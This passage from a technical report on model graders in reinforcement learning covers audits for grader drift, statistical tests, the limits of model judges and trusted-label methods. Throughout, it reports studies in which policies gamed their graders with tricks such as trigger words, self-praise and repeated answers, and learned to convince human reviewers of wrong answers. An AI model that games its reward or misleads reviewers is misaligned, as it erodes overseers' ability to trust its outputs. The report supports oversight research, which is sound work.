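The supervisor started ahead of the student because it had already trained on the task, so "weak" here refers to its small size. The student still overtook it and got about two thirds of the gain that correct labels would have given.

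They also looked at where the student's correct answers came from. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time, which supports the original explanation. But it was also right on 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on correct labels got wrong, so it must have learned something from the supervisor's labels that the other student didn't learn from the correct ones.

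This second source of improvement depends on the two models being different. The more similar the supervisor's and student's answers were at the start, the less the student gained. The correlation was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the difference in accuracy. Even a capable finished model may therefore be a poor teacher for a closely related model. An unrelated grader of similar strength would teach the student more and, judging by the subliminal-learning results, be less likely to pass on hidden traits.

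The weak-to-strong experiment is encouraging, but its student learned from a fixed set of labels, not through reinforcement learning. It never had a chance to search for answers that the supervisor would overrate, as a policy trained with GRPO can. The results therefore don't show that a successor would resist exploiting such answers.

### What developers say they do

Developers have used models' judgments in training since at least 2022, when Anthropic published its constitutional method, and they have described several different arrangements. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes a grader that reads the company's written safety policy while it scores answers, although the model being trained doesn't have that text in its prompt. Here too, the grader needs less skill because it has more information.

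Other developers let the grader change during training. DeepSeek has DeepSeek-V4 grade its own answers, and Moonshot describes a similar method in *Kimi K2* (2025). Kimi K2 acts as a critic that compares its own answers against a set of rubrics, and Moonshot keeps updating the critic on tasks whose answers a program can check.

These two designs are closer to self-grading than to grading by a finished model. Moonshot's updates address the problem of a policy outgrowing its critic, since the critic keeps learning from the policy's latest answers. Singh and colleagues found a similar approach useful. The method relies on the critic's skill at judging checkable work carrying over to essays and advice. That may be partly true, since both require careful reading, but a critic can't learn from math problems whether a piece of advice is wise.

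A reader can learn from descriptions like these what kind of grader a developer used, but developers seldom publish the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's last rollouts, or the share of the reward that came from a model rather than a program. They also usually leave unclear whether an earlier finished model graded any of the training, and on which tasks. Gupta and Joshi found that academic studies also rarely describe the grader in enough detail for others to reproduce its errors.

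Companies that use model graders have produced very capable systems, which is some evidence that the practice works. Those results would be hard to explain if the grades were mostly noise or if policies routinely collapsed. A developer can also reasonably argue that users would notice if training had made answers much worse.

But a model can turn out to be capable even if its grader made many errors. Rad and colleagues' policies improved even when the grader wrongly failed 70% of good programs or wrongly passed 70% of bad ones, and someone who saw only the improved policy could not have told which kind of error the grader had made. A new model also usually has better pretraining data and more computing power than the last, so the grader may have contributed little to its improvement. And developers are less likely to release models whose training went wrong.

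Public test scores don't settle the question either, because many of them come from tasks with known answers. A developer can grade those tasks with programs during training and would need a model mainly for open-ended work. A successor whose grader rewarded polished but mistaken research summaries could still score very well in mathematics and coding.

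## How to sample human checks so that they detect drift

Collecting more verdicts from a grader won't reveal that it favors polish over accuracy. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for graders that compare answers in pairs. If elaborate answers keep winning, they may be better, or the grader may favor elaboration. The verdicts fit both explanations equally well, because raising the assumed quality of elaborate answers in a model of the grader, and lowering the assumed bias to match, leaves all the model's predictions unchanged. In 48 sets of verdicts from real models, even 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about how much of the preference was bias.

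Developers can test the grader for bias by showing it the same content in a plain and an elaborate version, but such tests find only biases they have already thought of. A human audit can find others if people check the right rollouts and enough of them.

### The basic audit

An audit that can detect drift has five steps.

1. Save every rollout with its grade, and divide the training run into stretches of, say, 100 updates.
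2. Draw rollouts at random from each stretch, with at most one per prompt.
3. Have people grade them without seeing the grader's score.
4. Calculate the grader's false-positive rate from the rollouts that people call bad and its false-negative rate from those they call good, with a 95% interval for each.
5. Compare both rates with those from earlier stretches.

Hiding the grader's verdict from reviewers helps because those who see it may start to agree with it, which would make the grader look more accurate than it is. Hiding which part of training a rollout came from also helps, as does mixing early and late rollouts in the same batch. Otherwise, if reviewers become stricter over the months, the grader will seem to have changed.

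The limit of one rollout per prompt matters because a grader that misjudges one answer to a question will often misjudge the others. The formula Kohli used to count effective votes on a panel also applies here. If people check eight rollouts per prompt and the grader's errors on them have a correlation of 0.5, 870 checks provide only as much information as 193 independent ones.

Reviewers should give two verdicts on each answer, one using the rubric and one on whether the answer is good overall. The rubric verdict shows whether the grader applied the criteria correctly, and the overall verdict can reveal gaps in the rubric.

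### Correcting the pass rate

A developer who knows the grader's error rates can use the number of rollouts that pass to estimate how many are actually good. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. *Sensitivity* is the share of good rollouts that the grader passes, or one minus the false-negative rate. *Specificity* is the share of bad rollouts that it rejects, or one minus the false-positive rate.

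The pass rate equals the false-positive rate plus J times the share of good rollouts. Solving for that share gives

share of good rollouts = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is J. With a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and a pass rate of 0.60, the share is

(0.60 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.50

So half the rollouts are good, although 60% pass. With these error rates, the raw pass rate overstates the share of good rollouts when that share is below 75% and understates it when the share is above 75%.

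Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator. An error of one percentage point in the pass rate moves the estimate by 1.7 points when J is 0.6 and by 10 points when J is 0.1. The error rates are also estimates, which adds more uncertainty. Suppose people have labeled 100 good and 100 bad rollouts, half of all rollouts are good, and the pass rate is known almost exactly. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a 95% interval of about ±9 points with a specificity of 0.7. If specificity falls to 0.2, J falls to 0.1 and the interval widens to ±49 points, which covers nearly every possible value.

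The correction also requires error rates that apply to the rollouts being graded. Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate when the share of good rollouts changes, as long as the grader's error rates on good rollouts and on bad rollouts stay the same. Training against a grader tends to change these rates, because training reinforces the bad rollouts that the grader passes.

By the end of the self-grading run that Zhou analyzed most closely, the judge passed about 92% of answers, although only about 20% were correct. A developer who corrected that pass rate with the judge's error rates from before training would estimate that about 86% of answers were correct. Remeasuring the error rates would remove the bias, but J was by then so close to zero that the estimate would be too unstable to use.

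*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar failure when one set of judge error rates was applied to two models. On biology questions, a Gemma 4 judge had a J of 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the shared correction put it 21.8 points behind, with an interval of 11.7 to 34.1 points, so the wrong result looked certain. A judge's error rates can differ in the same way between early and late versions of a policy, so every stretch of training needs its own human labels.

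### How many checks to make

Suppose the grader passes 5% of bad rollouts early in training, and the developer wants to know if this rises to 10%. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a comparison of two equal samples, the number of bad rollouts needed from each stretch is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

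The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 435.

Suppose the grader passes 22 of 435 bad rollouts in one period and 44 of 435 in a later one. The rates are 5.1% and 10.1%, with 95% intervals of about 3.4% to 7.5% and 7.6% to 13.3%. With much smaller samples, the intervals would overlap heavily and the developer couldn't tell a real rise from chance.

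People don't know which rollouts are bad until they have graded them, so they have to check more than 435.

| Share of rollouts that are bad | Checks needed per stretch |
|---|---|
| 75% | 580 |
| 50% | 870 |
| 20% | 2,175 |

The number of checks needed therefore increases as the policy improves. At ten minutes each, 870 checks take 145 hours and cover only one stretch and one kind of task. A developer who wants the same assurance separately for medicine, law and programming needs three such samples.

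Larger changes can be detected with much smaller samples. Detecting a rise from 5% to 20% takes about 76 bad rollouts per stretch, and detecting the rise from 65% to 91% in Zhou's run would take about 41. A modest audit can therefore catch a grader that is collapsing, but it may miss a slow decline for a long time.

Pooling tasks can hide a serious problem in one of them. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a drop in quality confined to one topic, on a criterion where a cheap grader couldn't detect it. A monitor that combined all topics never detected the drop, even when it sent 30% of items to a stronger model, but one that tracked each topic separately detected it with the same budgets.

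Random checks can miss a rare fault, but the number of checks limits how common an undetected fault is likely to be. If a fault affects 1% of rollouts, the chance that 300 random checks all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Finding none in 300 checks therefore puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of checks, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks.

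Even a rate just below 1% could give the policy tens of thousands of chances to learn a trick in a large run. The audit result also applies only to the stretch of training that people sampled, so a clean audit early on is of little use if the policy learns a trick later, as some of Liu, Yu and colleagues' policies did.

### Aiming the checks

Most random checks fall on ordinary rollouts that the grader graded correctly, so a developer can find more mistakes per hour by looking where they are likely to be. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking cases where verifiers disagree, as well as answers that earn unusually high rewards with little independent support. The developer can also check new kinds of answer, such as a sudden spread of rollouts that imitate Python output. Similarly, the exploitation rate from the grader-swapping experiments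 counts only credit that the policy has recently gained.

Each of these methods can miss some grading errors. High-scoring rollouts include the successful exploits but none of the good answers that the grader wrongly failed. Disagreement between two graders reveals a mistake only if one of them avoids it, and policies have learned to fool several models at once. A search for new kinds of answer can miss a flaw that was present from the start and has slowly become more common.

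Samples aimed at suspected errors also exaggerate how often the grader is wrong. The developer can correct for this by choosing each rollout with a known probability and weighting it by one divided by that probability. If the probability is 2%, each checked rollout stands for 50. The weights cancel out the uneven selection, so the weighted total is right on average, whichever rollouts the developer aimed at.

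Suppose a stretch of training contains 10,000 rollouts, and two graders disagree about 1,000 of them. The developer checks 20% of the disputed rollouts and 2% of the rest.

| | Disputed | Undisputed |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Checked | 200 | 180 |
| Wrongly passed, among those checked | 80 | 9 |
| Weight of each | 5 | 50 |
| Estimated number wrongly passed | 400 | 450 |

The reviewers found 89 wrong passes in 380 checks, or 23%. The weighted estimate is 850 wrong passes in 10,000 rollouts, or 8.5%. To get the false-positive rate, the developer would divide 850 by the number of bad rollouts, estimated with the same weights.

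More than half of the estimated errors are in the group where the graders agreed. If the developer had checked only disputed rollouts, no weighting could have recovered these 450 errors, so every rollout needs some chance of selection. But a very small chance makes the estimate imprecise. Each mistake found among the undisputed rollouts adds 50 to the total, so the estimate differs by 100 depending on whether reviewers happen to find eight or ten.

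*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that automatically sets each item's probability of a human check. The method starts with uniform random checks and uses the results to learn where the human verdict is hard to predict from the models' verdicts. It then checks those items more often, but keeps a minimum probability for every item. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, it needed about 870 human labels to reach a chosen precision, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

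That 21% saving is useful but modest, and it may be smaller in other settings. When Li sampled more as evidence of a problem accumulated, the method did no better on the faintest drift than sampling at a fixed rate with the same budget. A sensible compromise for a training run is to spend part of the budget on suspicious rollouts and the rest on uniform random checks, which give a baseline that doesn't depend on guesses about where errors will be.

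The same weights can also correct the reward. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies a version of GRPO in which a strong verifier checks a limited number of rollouts and the trainer lowers the reward of any exploit the verifier catches. If a bad rollout would get a reward of 1 and has a one-in-four chance of being checked, giving it −3 when caught makes its average reward zero (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3), the same as if the verifier had checked every time. However, once checks affect the reward, training also optimizes the policy against the checker. To measure whether the correction worked, the developer needs a set of human labels that is never used in training.

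### Checking repeatedly without false alarms

The 5% risk of a false alarm applies to one comparison. If a developer makes 20 independent comparisons and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Repeating the test after every new label also raises the risk. When Li did this with a standard test on a moving window of recent results, the test gave a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs where nothing had changed.

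A *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, accumulates evidence over time instead of starting again with each sample. To watch for a rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to 10%, the developer keeps a running score that starts at zero and updates it after each bad rollout that people identify:

- If the grader passed the rollout, add ln(0.10 ÷ 0.05) = 0.693.
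- If the grader rejected it, subtract 0.054, since ln(0.90 ÷ 0.95) = −0.054.
- If the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.
- If the score reaches a chosen threshold, raise an alarm.

One wrong pass adds about as much to the score as 13 correct rejections take away, so the score stays near zero at a wrong-pass rate of 5% and climbs at 10%. The reset prevents a long good record early in training from delaying a later alarm.

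With a threshold of 4, six wrong passes in a row would trigger an alarm. By a standard approximation, the test would give about one false alarm per 4,000 bad rollouts and would need about 160 bad rollouts, on average, to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. Comparing two samples would take far more, 435 per stretch, partly because the CUSUM test treats the starting rate as known. If the true starting rate were 7%, false alarms would be much more frequent, so the developer still needs a good baseline sample.

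An *anytime-valid* test limits the chance of a false alarm however often the developer looks at the results. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, for each new label, bets part of it that the error rate has changed. If the error rate hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A stake of 20 is therefore good evidence of a change, even after a thousand checks.

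Li compared this kind of test with Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM. Each had to detect when a slightly more lenient Gemini model replaced another Gemini model as the grader. On one dataset, the betting test detected the change in 97% of runs and gave false alarms in 3%. Page–Hinkley detected the change in only 8% and gave false alarms in 8%, even after Li tuned its threshold on separate runs with no change. On a second dataset, Page–Hinkley detected the change in 40% of runs, still well behind the betting test.

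Li's test used *anchors*, a fixed set of 200 human-labeled items that the grader rescored at regular intervals. The items and labels never change, so any shift in the scores must come from the grader. Anchors would help a developer who rents a grader, since the provider may replace the model without the developer noticing.

But anchors can't detect the drift that training causes. If the grader is frozen, its scores on the anchors stay the same even while the policy learns to fool it, because none of the anchors contain the new trick. Only fresh rollouts can reveal this drift, and using them alongside anchors helps to locate the cause. If errors rise on fresh rollouts but anchor scores hold steady, the policy's answers have changed. If the anchor scores move too, the grader has changed, and the policy's answers may have changed as well.

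### Stretching a small number of human labels

An audit produces a few hundred human labels, while the grader has marked millions of rollouts. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) combines the two to estimate how many rollouts are good:

estimate = grader's pass rate on all rollouts + average of (human grade − grader's grade) on the audited ones

Suppose the grader passes 60% of a very large number of rollouts, and people audit a random sample of them. If people's pass rate on that sample is 10 percentage points lower than the grader's, the estimated human pass rate for all the rollouts is 50%.

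The method gains precision when the grader and the reviewers usually agree, because the difference between their grades then varies less than the human grades do. If they agree too little, the correction adds noise. A refinement called PPI++ prevents this by giving the grader's grades less weight when they predict the human grades poorly, and no weight when they don't predict them at all.

The table compares the methods, assuming that people label 200 random rollouts, half of all rollouts are good, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.9. The first row uses the grader from the earlier example. Figures are 95% intervals in percentage points.

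| J | Pass-rate correction | Human labels alone | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | ±8.9 | ±6.9 | ±5.5 |
| 0.3 | ±18.8 | ±6.9 | ±6.5 |
| 0.1 | ±49 | ±6.9 | ±6.9 |

In every row, the pass-rate correction is less precise than ignoring the grader and averaging the human labels. Lee and colleagues' results imply that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction can beat human labels alone only when J is above about 0.71. None of the seven models they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark. The correction is still useful when the proportion of good rollouts differs between the labeled set and the rest, because that difference would bias PPI.

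Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept some bias in order to estimate the failure rate more accurately from very small samples. They estimate it together with the grader's error rates, which they keep within a range that the human labels make plausible. They do this separately for the grader's high-confidence and low-confidence verdicts. The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, and the gains were largest when human labels were scarcest. If the plausible range is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too.

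### Why a model can't replace most of the human labels

PPI improves precision only slightly in the table, even at J = 0.6. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a general limit on such gains. If a judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no unbiased method of combining its verdicts with a random sample of trusted labels can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited verdicts.

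They first show that the best possible saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true grades:

labels needed with the judge ÷ labels needed without it ≥ 1 − ρ²

1 − ρ² is the share of the variation in true grades that the verdicts don't explain. The rest of the proof shows that this share is at least one half. Let b be the model's accuracy, which is at least 50%.

1. The true grades are 1 with probability b and 0 otherwise, so their variance is b(1 − b).
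2. Convert each of the judge's verdicts into the probability x that the answer is right, given that verdict. The variance that remains is x(1 − x).
3. Count the judge's error as the probability it puts on the wrong conclusion. With probability x the answer is right and this error is 1 − x, and with probability 1 − x the answer is wrong and the error is x. The average error is 2x(1 − x), exactly twice the remaining variance.
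4. If the judge makes at least as many errors as the model, its error rate is at least 1 − b, so the remaining variance is at least (1 − b)/2.
5. Divided by the total variance b(1 − b), this leaves an unexplained share of at least 1/(2b). Since b can't exceed 1, the share is at least one half.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that if a yes-or-no judge is no more accurate than the model, the same is true after the conversion in step 2.

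A judge can seem excellent and still help little. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and a judge grades about 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones correctly. The judge rejects 90 of the 100 wrong answers, but also 90 of the 900 right ones. Half of its rejections are therefore mistakes, and only human labels can show which half. For this judge, 1 − ρ² is 0.61, so the developer still needs 61% of the labels it would need without the judge.

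Dorner and colleagues measured how many labels a model judge could replace on real benchmarks. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, the best models of 2024 could replace more than half of the labels only when they judged a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which uses expert comparisons of chatbot answers, GPT-4 could not replace more than half of the labels for any model it judged.

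The limit matters most to a developer training its strongest model, because a copy of the policy or an earlier model is likely to be no more accurate than the policy on many tasks. Human labels therefore remain almost as necessary as before. The proof also covers audits of the grader, where the "answer" is the grader's verdict and a reference grader judges whether that verdict is correct. If the reference grader is no more accurate than the training grader, it can reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate how often the training grader is wrong by at most half.

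Using the weaker judge's raw scores instead can make successive versions of the policy appear to get worse as they improve. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and the policy is right on every question the judge gets right. The policy then loses marks on exactly the questions that it gets right and the judge gets wrong. If the judge is 80% accurate, a policy that is 85% accurate scores 95%, and a later version that is 95% accurate scores only 85%.

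A more accurate judge relaxes the limit. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges, the developer may need as little as a quarter of the labels. Such a judge is possible at the frontier when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when the judge has an answer key or other information that the policy lacks. Dividing the questions by subject might also help, because a judge that is weaker overall can be stronger in some subjects. But when Dorner and colleagues had GPT-4 judge two stronger models on MMLU's 57 subjects, the saving in labels was less than half in every subject.

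The proof assumes that people label a random sample and that the aim is to estimate a rate, so it doesn't rule out larger savings from targeted checks. It also doesn't limit how much a model can help reviewers find individual faults. If a model flags many recent answers for citing a source that doesn't exist, a person can confirm the problem in a few minutes, without needing 435 bad rollouts. Reviewers still need the larger sample to find out how common the fault is and whether it is spreading.

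## What small amounts of trusted checking have achieved, and how reliable human checkers are

A developer with a few hundred trusted labels can use them to measure the grader or to correct the reward. Measuring the grader reveals drift but doesn't change what the policy learns. Correcting the reward with them may prevent drift, but the labels then no longer provide an independent check on the result.

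### Why labels used in training lose their independence

A policy may do unusually well on prompts with trusted labels because those prompts gave it reliable rewards, which makes them misleading as a test. Keeping some labels out of training solves this problem, but it doesn't help if the checkers consistently miss certain errors. Suppose the physicians who check medical answers often overlook wrong doses. If their verdicts count toward the reward, training stops discouraging wrong doses, and the same physicians will overlook them again in a fresh sample. The developer then needs someone who checks differently, such as a pharmacist with a dosing table.

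Choosing between versions of a policy also uses up labels, though more slowly. If 20 versions are each correct half the time and the developer tests each on a separate set of 200 labeled prompts, the highest score will be about 57% by luck.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model, the judge, rated codebases from 1 to 5, and a second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, keeping whichever version came closest to the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then gave no usable ratings, and the software recorded a 3 for every codebase. Because a constant 3 was closer to the average reference score than the judge's real ratings were, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the empty rubric.

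In that project, senior engineers set the reference scores for 15 of the 54 codebases, and a model tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average set the other 39. Fifteen cases are also too few to measure a judge's agreement with experts precisely. If a judge matches experts on 12 of 15, its true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 93%, and even that range is too optimistic if the judge was tuned on the same cases.

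### Known answers on a few prompts

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested how few known answers are needed to keep self-grading from collapsing. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. After each solution, they asked the same model whether the answer was correct and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with an answer key.

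When training continued well past that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer many times. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

They then gave the evaluator the correct answer on some prompts. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had answers for 10% of prompts, and declined only slightly at 1%. The policy could not distinguish these prompts from the others, because the answers appeared only in the evaluator's instructions.

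Rentschler and Roberts think the known answers keep the evaluator's standard of correctness from drifting. The form of the reward may also help. An answer with a 99% chance of "Yes" loses 0.01, while one with a 0.1% chance loses 6.9, nearly 700 times as much. One exposed trick can therefore cancel out the gains from hundreds of successful ones. Saunders's proposal to penalize tricks heavily when they are detected, even if detection is rare, works in a similar way. The researchers also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would have removed most of that penalty. A developer who uses pass-or-fail grades in ordinary GRPO shouldn't expect 1% to be enough.

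### Alternating with a trusted checker

Egashira and colleagues used pass-or-fail grades. In their arithmetic experiments, they replaced the flawed grader with an exact checker at regular intervals. For errors that had only caused a plateau, using the exact checker on one training step in ten was mostly enough to let the policy keep improving. With the grader that passed anything containing "python", exact checking on one step in ten only slightly delayed the policy's collapse, but exact checking on every second step prevented it.

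A rough calculation shows why the interval matters. Let q be the share of grades that come from the exact checker and a the accuracy of honest work. The trick passes only when the flawed grader is in use, so

average grade for the trick = 1 − q

average grade for honest work = a

The trick earns less reward than honest work when q is greater than 1 − a. With exact grading throughout, the two policies reached accuracies of 86% and 94%, which put the thresholds for q at roughly 14% and 6%. Exact grading on one step in ten falls between these thresholds, and one in two is well above both. Early in training, honest work succeeds only about a fifth of the time, so the threshold is much higher and a policy can collapse before honest work becomes the better strategy.

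In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger even when its accuracy recovered. The flawed grader then passed every answer, so the training steps it graded contributed nothing and the policy learned only from the exact checker. If the developer later removed the exact checker, the flawed grader's scores would not discourage wrong answers.

### Choosing which problems to label

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether it matters which problems are given correct answers. They trained Qwen3 models on about 17,000 math problems, using the majority vote among the model's own answers as the default label. They could replace that label with the correct answer for 20% of the problems.

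A wrong majority vote does the most damage when it reverses the update. Suppose five of eight rollouts give the same wrong answer and the other three are right. The vote gives the wrong answers an advantage of +0.77 and the right ones −1.29, while correct grades would give −0.77 and +1.29. Wang and colleagues measure the damage with

gap = √(sum over rollouts of (correct advantage − advantage from the vote)²)

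The gap here is 5.7, the largest possible for eight rollouts. If the other three answers were also wrong, correct grades would produce no update, and the gap would be 2.8. If the majority were right, the gap would be zero and a label would be wasted.

Calculating the gap requires the correct answer, so they trained two small classifiers to estimate it from features such as rollout length and how the answers were divided. The first identified problems where the majority was probably right, and the trainer kept the majority answer for those. The second predicted the gap for the rest. The trainer obtained correct answers for the problems with the largest predicted gaps and dropped the others from the update. The table gives average scores on six math benchmarks.

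| Source of training labels | 1.7B policy | 4B policy | 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority vote only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% correct answers, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% correct answers, chosen by the true gap | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20% correct answers, chosen by the predicted gap, doubtful problems dropped | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
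| All correct answers | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labeling randomly chosen problems did not prevent collapse and barely changed the scores, because the policy still trained on wrong majority votes for many of the other problems. Choosing which problems to label by their true gap mostly prevented collapse but scored lower than the method that only predicted the gap and dropped doubtful problems. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from dropping those problems. Even the labels on randomly chosen problems worked better when the policy trained on them alone.

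A developer could apply this lesson without buying labels by leaving out prompts on which the grader is probably wrong, but would need some way to recognize them. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers to do this using the correct answers they had bought.

### A proof checker as the trusted source

When the correct answer to a problem isn't known, a formal proof can sometimes confirm the model's answer. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) had the policy answer each math problem eight times and sent only the most common answer to a system built around Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. If the system proved the answer correct, every rollout with that answer earned a reward. If it didn't, the trainer slightly penalized the majority answer and favored the more popular of the remaining answers. One check covered all eight rollouts. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks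 of mathematics, coding and general skills.

| Policy | Majority vote | Model judge | Proof check | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 34.0% | 35.4% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.9% | 30.9% | 31.9% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 41.6% | 43.9% | 43.9% |

The proof check matched the answer key, but the differences between methods may be partly luck. Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the majority answer when the proof failed. By their formula, that should give exactly the same rewards as plain majority voting, since the majority answer earns the reward either way. Yet it scored 0.4 to 7.3 points lower. If the two methods were identical, variation between runs could be larger than most of the gaps in the table.

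The proof system also made mistakes. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were correct, compared with 75.9% for a model judge. Lean itself is very reliable, but a language model first has to translate the problem into formal language. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

A much less accurate check can also be useful if the developer gives it limited influence. Gupta and Joshi describe a tool-based checker that was right in only 25% to 39% of the cases it approved. Weighting votes by its verdicts beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding the answers it rejected made results worse.

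### Why these results may not carry over to people

The trusted labels in these training experiments came from answer keys, an exact program and a proof checker. Labels from people would cost far more. One answer-key entry can be used to grade every rollout for a problem, including rollouts the policy hasn't written yet, but a person has to grade each essay separately.

Egashira and colleagues trained their policies for 500 steps with 256 rollouts per step. To cover every second step, the trusted checker must grade 64,000 rollouts. At ten minutes each, people would need nearly 10,700 hours to do this for one small experiment, and grading even one step in ten would take them over 2,100 hours. People can supply trusted labels in less time by writing reference answers or rubrics, but a model must then apply them.

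### Finding reward hacking in training records

Automated monitoring may let a small team of reviewers concentrate on suspicious changes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes an AI agent that searches training records for signs of reward hacking. To test it, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a normal rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 for a planted feature, such as particular words or praise of the answer itself. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

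The agent had access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what the policy might be exploiting, measured how common that feature was at different steps, and narrowed down when it began to spread. The best version found all six cases, with estimates of when the spread began that were off by 20 steps on average, and cost about five cents per run. A simpler monitor, which judged three answers at each of 16 points in training without comparing answers across those points, missed three of the six.

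The researchers tested the detectors only on the six runs with hacking, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. A detector that always raised an alarm would also have caught all six, though it would not have shown when the hacking began. The agent's explanations were sometimes wrong. In one run, the policy had learned to add a friendly closing phrase, but the agent attributed the hacking to longer answers and self-praise.

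The planted features were all visible in the text, but hacks that depend on meaning are harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi describe a test on synthetic coding records that scored a detector by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Letting the detector compare ten records at once raised its overall score from 0.45 to 0.63, but its score on hacks that depended on the meaning of the code stayed between 0 and 0.4.

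Human auditors can use the agent's comparison method. An auditor who reads only the latest high-scoring answers may mistake a new habit for the policy's normal style. Reading answers from before, during and after a suspected change makes the habit easier to notice, and counting how often it appears shows whether training is reinforcing it.

### How often people agree, and what their errors do to an audit

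People agree well when they know exactly what to look for. In the reward-hacking study, five authors labeled a described trick as absent, weak or dominant in each of 120 answers, without knowing when in training the policy had written them. Pairs of authors agreed on 85.1% of the answers on average, and all five agreed on 70.8%. One author called the trick absent and another called it dominant in only one case.

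Overall quality is harder to agree on. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, its contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time on which of two answers was better. If two reviewers make independent mistakes on yes-or-no questions and are each right with probability c, they agree with probability

c² + (1 − c)²

Agreement of 73% corresponds to c = 0.84, so each reviewer would be wrong about one time in six. But some disagreements reflect different preferences, in which case neither reviewer is wrong.

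Errors at that rate can distort an audit. Suppose half of all rollouts are bad, and the grader passes 5% of the bad ones and 90% of the good ones. Out of 100 rollouts, reviewers who are right 84% of the time call 50 bad, but eight of those are actually good. The grader passes about seven of those eight and two of the other 42, so its false-positive rate appears to be about 19% instead of 5%. If the true rate doubles to 10%, the measured rate rises only to about 23%, and detecting the change takes over three times as many labels as it would with perfect reviewers.

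Three reviewers voting on each answer would be right 93% of the time if their mistakes were independent. Their mistakes are probably less independent on answers that training has made convincing, since the same features may mislead all three.

Even carefully prepared labels contain errors. Gupta and Joshi cite annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database questions and wrong labels on about 20% of PRM800K, a collection of judgments on individual steps of mathematical reasoning. Errors can also arise after people finish labeling. In Wahi's work on contracts, the software that loaded human reviewers' decisions reversed some of them, and an automatic optimizer then deleted correct compliance rules to match a corrupted label.

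### Wrong answers that convince people

Training a model can also make its reviewers less accurate. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the models more often convinced people that their answers were correct, but they were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Zhou's self-graded policies later had a similar effect on language-model judges.

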